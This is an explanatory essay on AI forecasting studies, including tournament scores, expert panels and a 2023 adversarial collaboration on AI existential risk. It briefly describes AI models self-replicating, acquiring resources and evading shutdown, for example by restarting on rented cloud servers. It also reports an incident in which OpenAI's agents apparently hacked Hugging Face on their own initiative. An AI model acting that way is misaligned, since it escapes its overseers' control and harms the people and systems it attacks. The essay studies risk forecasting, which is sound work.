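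Arguments had not changed the participants' minds. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of them, and most still kept their forecasts.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, a count that probably treats the same question about different years as separate questions. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

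| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these four results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. But Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier finding that the two groups hardly differed in their forecasts for the same three language tests in 2030. The likely explanation is that their central guesses were similar but the experts gave very fast progress a higher probability.

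Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

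Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, neither group's individual forecasters beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. A forecaster can therefore earn a good overall score by predicting continuity and still miss the rare acceleration at issue in arguments about pace.

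### What one surprise should do to a reader's trust

The olympiad result shows how to use a forecast that turned out badly for both sides. The event happened, so the two Brier scores are:

- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835
- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Lower scores are better, so the experts did slightly less badly. Anyone who had shrugged and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The *likelihood ratio* is more useful for deciding whom to trust. It is the probability one side gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other side gave. Here it is the experts' 0.086 divided by the superforecasters' 0.023, or about 3.7. A reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better understanding of AI progress should, after the olympiad, favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. A reader who had favoured the superforecasters by four to one because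 of their record should now be close to undecided, giving the superforecasters a probability of 52%.

That is a large shift for one question, but it assumes that one of the two groups has the right picture, and both may be wrong. The same result would favor someone who had given the gold medal a 60% chance over the experts by a factor of seven.

Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results would also be a mistake, because all four largely reflect language models improving faster than people expected. The product, about 65 to 1, would make a neutral reader more than 98% sure of the experts, but it counts the same surprise four times. A neutral reader might fairly end up between 80% and 90% sure.

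This evidence concerns who understands near-term AI progress and has much less bearing on extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so the two groups would still have disagreed about the danger even if the superforecasters had conceded the argument about timing.

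The institute also found that accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of each long-term risk, so neither side can claim to have the better forecasters.

Sceptics about AI risk could point instead to the reciprocal scores. Superforecasters in the top fifth on these scores put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and AI experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%, both well below the medians for their groups. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they are a small community whose members often talk to each other.

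More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. Both groups think it more likely that he won't have, in which case the ratio will be 0.91 / 0.99, or 0.92, which should hardly change anyone's view.

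### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded what people thought in 2022. Since June 2025 the institute has repeatedly surveyed one group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and plans to continue through 2028. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

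*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results. Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic about rapid change who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is a co-author, which should make the survey harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

Experts disagreed widely in the institute's first three waves of questions. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Profession explained very little of this disagreement. Of the institute's 408 comparisons among the four professions, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

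On average, economists on the panel were no more sceptical than people from the industry, which is useful evidence in a debate where people often attribute each other's forecasts to their jobs. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies, and the heads of such companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel's median expert. The result therefore doesn't settle whether people who run AI companies exaggerate.

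*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth wave, in which the institute asked how much the use of AI would affect AI research itself. This effect is behind the current dispute over pace, and some experts think it could lead to an explosion in capabilities.

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives the best evidence of people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86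 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points, mostly because the superforecasters changed their answers. Nine months of news about AI may have narrowed the gap when four months of argument in 2022 did not, though the two exercises involved different people and different questions. About 74% of the forecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

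Some of the panel's questions are hard to resolve, because nobody can look up whether AI has become as important as electricity. The institute plans to settle some of them by letting the panellists vote. In the eighth wave, it asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts' median answer was 2050. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

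Voting also led to a mistake in the panel's first report. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. Their average prediction for the rapid version was 23%, which the institute wrongly reported as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

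In November 2025 an outside critic pointed out that the share of the panel expected to choose an outcome is different from the probability that the panel will decide on that outcome. Suppose a panellist is certain that 70% of the panel will choose moderate progress, 20% slow and 10% rapid. She answers 10% for rapid, but she thinks there is no chance that the panel will decide progress was rapid. Likewise, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Nobody can calculate the probability from the predicted share alone.

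The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description. The critic could find the mistake because the institute had printed the exact question in an appendix. But the original claim of "a 23% chance" was easy to quote, and readers who remember it are unlikely to have seen the correction.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also objects to one of the institute's summaries, arguing that the post on the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more confident about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but readers can compare the post with the report themselves.

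### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey whose forecasts can be checked much sooner. Around the start of 2025, it invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 421 people took part, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter. On the whole, they already thought AI was moving fast. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%.

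| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
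| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the technical tests look impressive, but about two-thirds of the participants made them after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. OpenAI has also since said that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen solutions during training.

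The participants did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Even this group, which was probably more excited about AI than almost anyone, expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The starting figure for revenue was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that with a correct one, the more optimistic forecasters would still have predicted only about $19 billion. The participants also expected the public to become much more worried than it did.

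Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April. Questions that depend on a company's own ratings have to allow for the company changing them.

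People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher scores on the tests than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for the later group. One reason may be that test scores are not their main disagreement. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree about how much progress towards it a high score indicates.

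The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, drew a bolder conclusion from the results. Participants had been about right on test scores, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that this would "naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for 2030. The inference is naive because people who expected human-level AI later had done just as well on the same questions, so the same reasoning would put their dates on track too.

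Several of the group's members did well individually. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three overestimated progress on at least one test but did better than most on the questions about cybersecurity and public concern. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved. That was a sensible precaution, but a sceptic would still prefer a judge who had not co-written the best-known forecast of rapid progress.

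### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and quickly surpass human abilities. Early in 2026, its authors compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, although revenue had grown faster than in the scenario. They also found a closer race between companies, estimating the leader's advantage at zero to two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

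Their worst miss was on how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. They explain that their starting figure was too high because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Their estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. They think the grade is arguably too harsh, since there had been progress during the year from a lower starting point. They may be right, but an independent judge should make that kind of adjustment.

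Readers found similar problems in the less numerical predictions. The scenario had said that companies would update their models "frequently", and one reader took this to mean every day or week. Another objected to the claim that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The evidence given was that Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted higher danger levels, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its higher level.

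Still, very few people who publish dramatic predictions go back and measure how far off they were, and these authors did so even though the result was unfavorable to them. People can draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who expected little from AI can say that the scenario's pace was more than 50% too high, while someone who fears it can say that two-thirds of that pace would delay the dangerous part by only a year or two. The authors warned that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to tell with confidence whether the rapid takeoff they describe will begin in 2027.

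## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Critics of the 2022 tournament said its experts and superforecasters stayed so far apart on AI because the two groups had hardly engaged with each other and few of the experts could make a good case for worry. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations by paying 22 people to spend eight weeks on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

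Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A collapse counts only if the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. They considered four possible reasons why people disagree about the risk:

- The two sides have not engaged with each other or do not understand each other's arguments.
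- They expect different things to happen by 2030.
- They expect different things to happen later.
- They disagree about matters much broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Eight weeks of discussion

In the tournament, the 11 sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely.

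The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on the subject at DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where the organisers stepped in a few times when people became combative.

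The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that people could answer in ten minutes, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. Participants estimated how likely an event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers used these two answers and each participant's overall forecast to work out how likely that participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

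### Small changes of mind

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average sceptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

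So the gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but the discussion accounts for only part of that. For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports answers from scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These are recollections, and most scientists in such projects have new experimental results to respond to, whereas the people arguing about AI had little new evidence except the news.

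Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and their lists for the opposing side mostly matched the arguments that side gave for itself. For instance, concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and sceptics knew that concerned participants thought companies had incentives to be careless.

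One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary posted for discussion, noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted its argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. That argument turned out to be close to the centre of the disagreement, so the sceptics may have understood the group's individual points better than the outlook behind them.

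### How much a question could change one mind

If people understand each other and still disagree, we would like to know what evidence could change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with the *value of information*, which is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief.

Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance. She finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower her forecast to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. The numbers have to balance:

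25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

If her possible future forecasts averaged 20%, she would already have reason to say 20% today, so she can't expect the answer to a question to raise or lower her forecast on average. A useful question must have a reasonable chance of moving her forecast a long way in at least one direction.

The published figures fit a standard formula from information theory. For a move from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*, the size of the change is:

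D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The logarithms are to base 10. The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by the chance of each answer:

Value of information = P(yes) × D(belief if yes, belief now) + P(no) × D(belief if no, belief now)

In the example, a yes produces a change of about 0.054 and a no produces a change of about 0.0025. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or roughly 0.013. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 0.244 for the same person, so this question scores about 5% as much.

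That percentage makes it possible to compare the two groups. Someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even knowing the outcome in advance would score only 0.0034. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's best question, the median was worth 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. People's best questions differed, though, and no single question due to resolve by 2030 was worth more than 2.43% to the median concerned participant or 1.15% to the median sceptic.

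### How much a question could bring two people together

The answer to a question can inform both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The *value of discrimination* measures how much two people should expect the answer to narrow the gap between them. If this value is negative, they should expect to disagree more.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example of a nearly perfect question, one whose answer would settle almost all of a disagreement. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%.

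The real participants found nothing like this. Their best shared question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question would bring 49 closer together than any other question would. The next best question would do so for only seven.

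The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| Chance of catastrophe | Now | If METR finds the abilities | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The organisers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The gap itself they measured on a logarithmic scale, by asking how much each person would gain in accuracy by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, this comes to:

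Gap = (a − b) × (log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b)))

Value of discrimination = gap now − [P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no]

For Blake and Yael, the gap is now 0.493. It would become 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.466, which is about 5.35% lower. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives a slightly smaller fall, to about 21.7.

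By either calculation, answering one of the best questions that 22 capable people could find in two months would settle about a twentieth of the disagreement. A positive finding from METR would move Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would come closer only if METR found nothing, and then mainly because Yael would worry less.

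Yael herself expects no change in her forecast on average, since 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is the 22.9% she started with. The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the finding is less likely than she thinks. If he is right, the gap should fall by nearly two points instead of one. Questions like this help most when people disagree about whether something will happen, but the participants disagreed more about what events would mean.

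### What the two groups wanted to know

The next table shows median answers to some of the other questions. The medians in a row come from different people, so they are not consistent with each other in the way one person's forecasts should be. *Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if yes / no, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / no, sceptics |
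|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
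| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment and the people who study it. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would try to gain power, for example by influencing an election. Further research on one group's questions would therefore do little to persuade the other. Several popular debate topics, including near-term economic growth and mandatory government testing of AI, had no value as evidence for the median person in either group.

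The table row about a pause is the closest the study came to the present dispute over pace. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% in a world that had enforced a pause, while the median sceptic would hardly change their estimate. These figures are not estimates of what a pause would achieve, because most participants seem to have also imagined what else would be true of a world in which governments had agreed to stop, including whatever had frightened them into it.

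People could still disagree about the risk from AI even after enormous economic changes. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought people could get that much useful work out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

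### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The organisers asked about extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

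| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. On this measure, the sceptics seem to expect trouble later than the concerned group does. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

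In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics said the delay might be so long because some important tasks could still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because robots might improve more slowly than software. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that such AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

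This agreement is easy to overstate. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the year 3023, and the list mixes extinction with outcomes that humanity could survive. The timing also matters a great deal for policy today, because someone who expects the danger in 2400 rather than 2045 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations.

A low forecast did not always mean little concern. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The groups may also be closer on more specific dangers. In the online discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far been "relatively aligned" on the biological and cybersecurity risks of AI.

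### Different ideas of what needs proving

Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants found it stranger to suppose that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given that many large animals went extinct after humans arrived.

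A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi described how the estimated risk depends heavily on whether people assume survival or disaster happens by default. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. If there are five, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Concerned participants list what must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the risk is about 41%. None of the probabilities in either list looks extreme, and someone could accept both lists without noticing that they conflict.

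This helps explain a limit of the podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues, which traced most disagreement about extinction to causal claims and forecasts. People may disagree about a causal claim because they disagree about whether a long theoretical argument is ever good evidence. The sceptics mostly thought such arguments fail in practice, and wanted demonstrations. The concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to a technology with no precedent.

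The same difference shows up in whom people trusted. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant valued news that alignment researchers had become less worried at 2.43% of a crystal ball, while the median sceptic gave it no value. One sceptic said alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he was not sure he should follow them if they changed their views.

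Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were just planning to follow the crowd. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. That is reasonable, but it means a finding's weight can depend on who accepts it. To persuade both sides, an institution needs judges whom each side already trusts. A panel of alignment researchers would fail to persuade these sceptics, however good its evidence.

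Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that people who trust long arguments about AI may not trust them on other subjects, in which case they could be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history, as the concerned group does, has to rely on theory, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. Comparing how the same people reason about another subject would help settle this, and the institute has listed it as a possible project.

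### Weaknesses in the design

The organisers chose people for their opinions, but the two groups also differed in profession and social circle. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, used to forecasting questions that resolve within months. The concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. With 11 people on each side, nobody can separate the effect of believing that AI is dangerous from the effects of training or social circle. A better comparison would include more worried superforecasters and more sceptical AI researchers.

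The selection of participants also limits what one can conclude from the fact that the sceptics did not change their minds. A superforecaster in the online discussion argued that if careful people study a long argument for many hours and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weak. Others replied that the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed with it. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics thought their resistance was still some evidence, since closer study could have exposed flaws in their earlier thinking.

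The small sample also makes the ranking of questions unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could account for many of the differences between questions, though a few of the top questions held up. The forecasts could also be unstable. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of the risk of catastrophe if such events happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their initial forecast. One person's answer was 90% and another's was 6%.

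A more serious problem for the method is that people may not know what would change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but within weeks several had lowered their forecasts because politicians were paying attention. The two measures of a crux depend entirely on people's predictions of how their forecasts would change, so the figure of 5% could be much too low. It could also be too high if people later find reasons to dismiss a result they had promised to accept.

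*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the more basic objection that the risk shouldn't be expressed as a single probability. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind and recommends reporting both the lowest and highest probabilities. Some of the study's disagreement might look smaller if participants' forecasts were given as ranges that overlapped. Many participants said their forecasts were highly speculative, but the formulas treat a guess of 0.1% as near-certainty that the event won't happen.

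Another problem was the study's definition of existential catastrophe. One reader estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the takeover risk he worried about, because he expected most AI takeovers to leave the economy growing and some humans alive, perhaps with no say over their future. The institute replied that its concerned advisers had thought the definition broad enough. It had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. But that question also leaves out a bloodless takeover. The institute accepted that it needed a better definition for future studies. It also called its question about AI displacing humans "highly imperfect", because the question would count as displacement a world in which people happily defer to good advice from machines.

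Another reader could not tell what it meant for an AI to avoid deactivation. It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting elsewhere whenever someone shut down a copy, or it could require breaking into secure private data centres, which is far harder. If some participants had the first meaning in mind and others the second, part of their disagreement over the study's best question was about its wording.

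The Forecasting Research Institute published the anonymised forecasts and its analysis code, so critics can recalculate every score. The stated aim of the original 2024 report was to explore the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, and its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of such collaboration.

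### Waiting for 2030

Most of the questions run until 2030. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model does not count towards the question about a pause, because that question requires enforced international agreements. The question about METR requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, so a single alarming incident would not be enough.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears more directly on another question, one of the most informative for the sceptics. The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it has shown "power-seeking behavior". Hacking on the system's own initiative counts as such behaviour, and the attack seems to qualify. A judge would still have to decide whether stopping a group of agents is the same as disabling the system they run on. In 2023 the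 median sceptic gave an attempt to disable or destroy a system for this reason a 5% chance, and said that it would raise the risk of catastrophe to 0.2%.

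## From a joint statement to shared tests: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of what AI will do to the world. Some of their members have since looked for evidence that would show which account is right. This has been difficult because they expect much the same things over the next few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. They are unsure of the dates, but think it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence in that time. They think progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation could then build a better one. Their scenario also includes an arms race between the United States and China, with corporate espionage and a build-up of weapons, according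 to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. They think AI may eventually automate most mental work, but expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In their view, AI can't gain the full range of human abilities in a laboratory because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

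### Two days looking for a disagreement

In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, held a closed workshop on using AI to do AI research. Larsen and Kapoor attended, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Over two days they looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

Carlini brought the two camps together and drafted a joint essay from his conversations with them. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk magazine published in November. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The two camps agreed on five forecasts:

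- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When it takes over one task, people will move to another. AI research will speed up, but not dramatically, because some other part of the work will hold it back.
- If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on all the capability tests that companies cited when they released GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
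- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Early that year most people will still have jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently. Even at the end of the year, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, barely agreed that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All three dates were two to four years later than they had been in April.

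Neither side had to concede anything to reach much of this agreement. The essay says only that AI *may* beat the experts on the tests and *may* fail to book a flight, so neither forecast can turn out to be false. The claim that AI will stay normal until it can do virtually everything is also nearly true by definition.

The two camps agree about what strong AGI would mean and disagree mainly about whether it will arrive within a decade. That question is close to the nearly perfect one that Rosenberg and colleagues imagined for Alice and Bob. Unfortunately, by the time strong AGI arrived, it would be too late to use the answer to decide how fast to develop AI.

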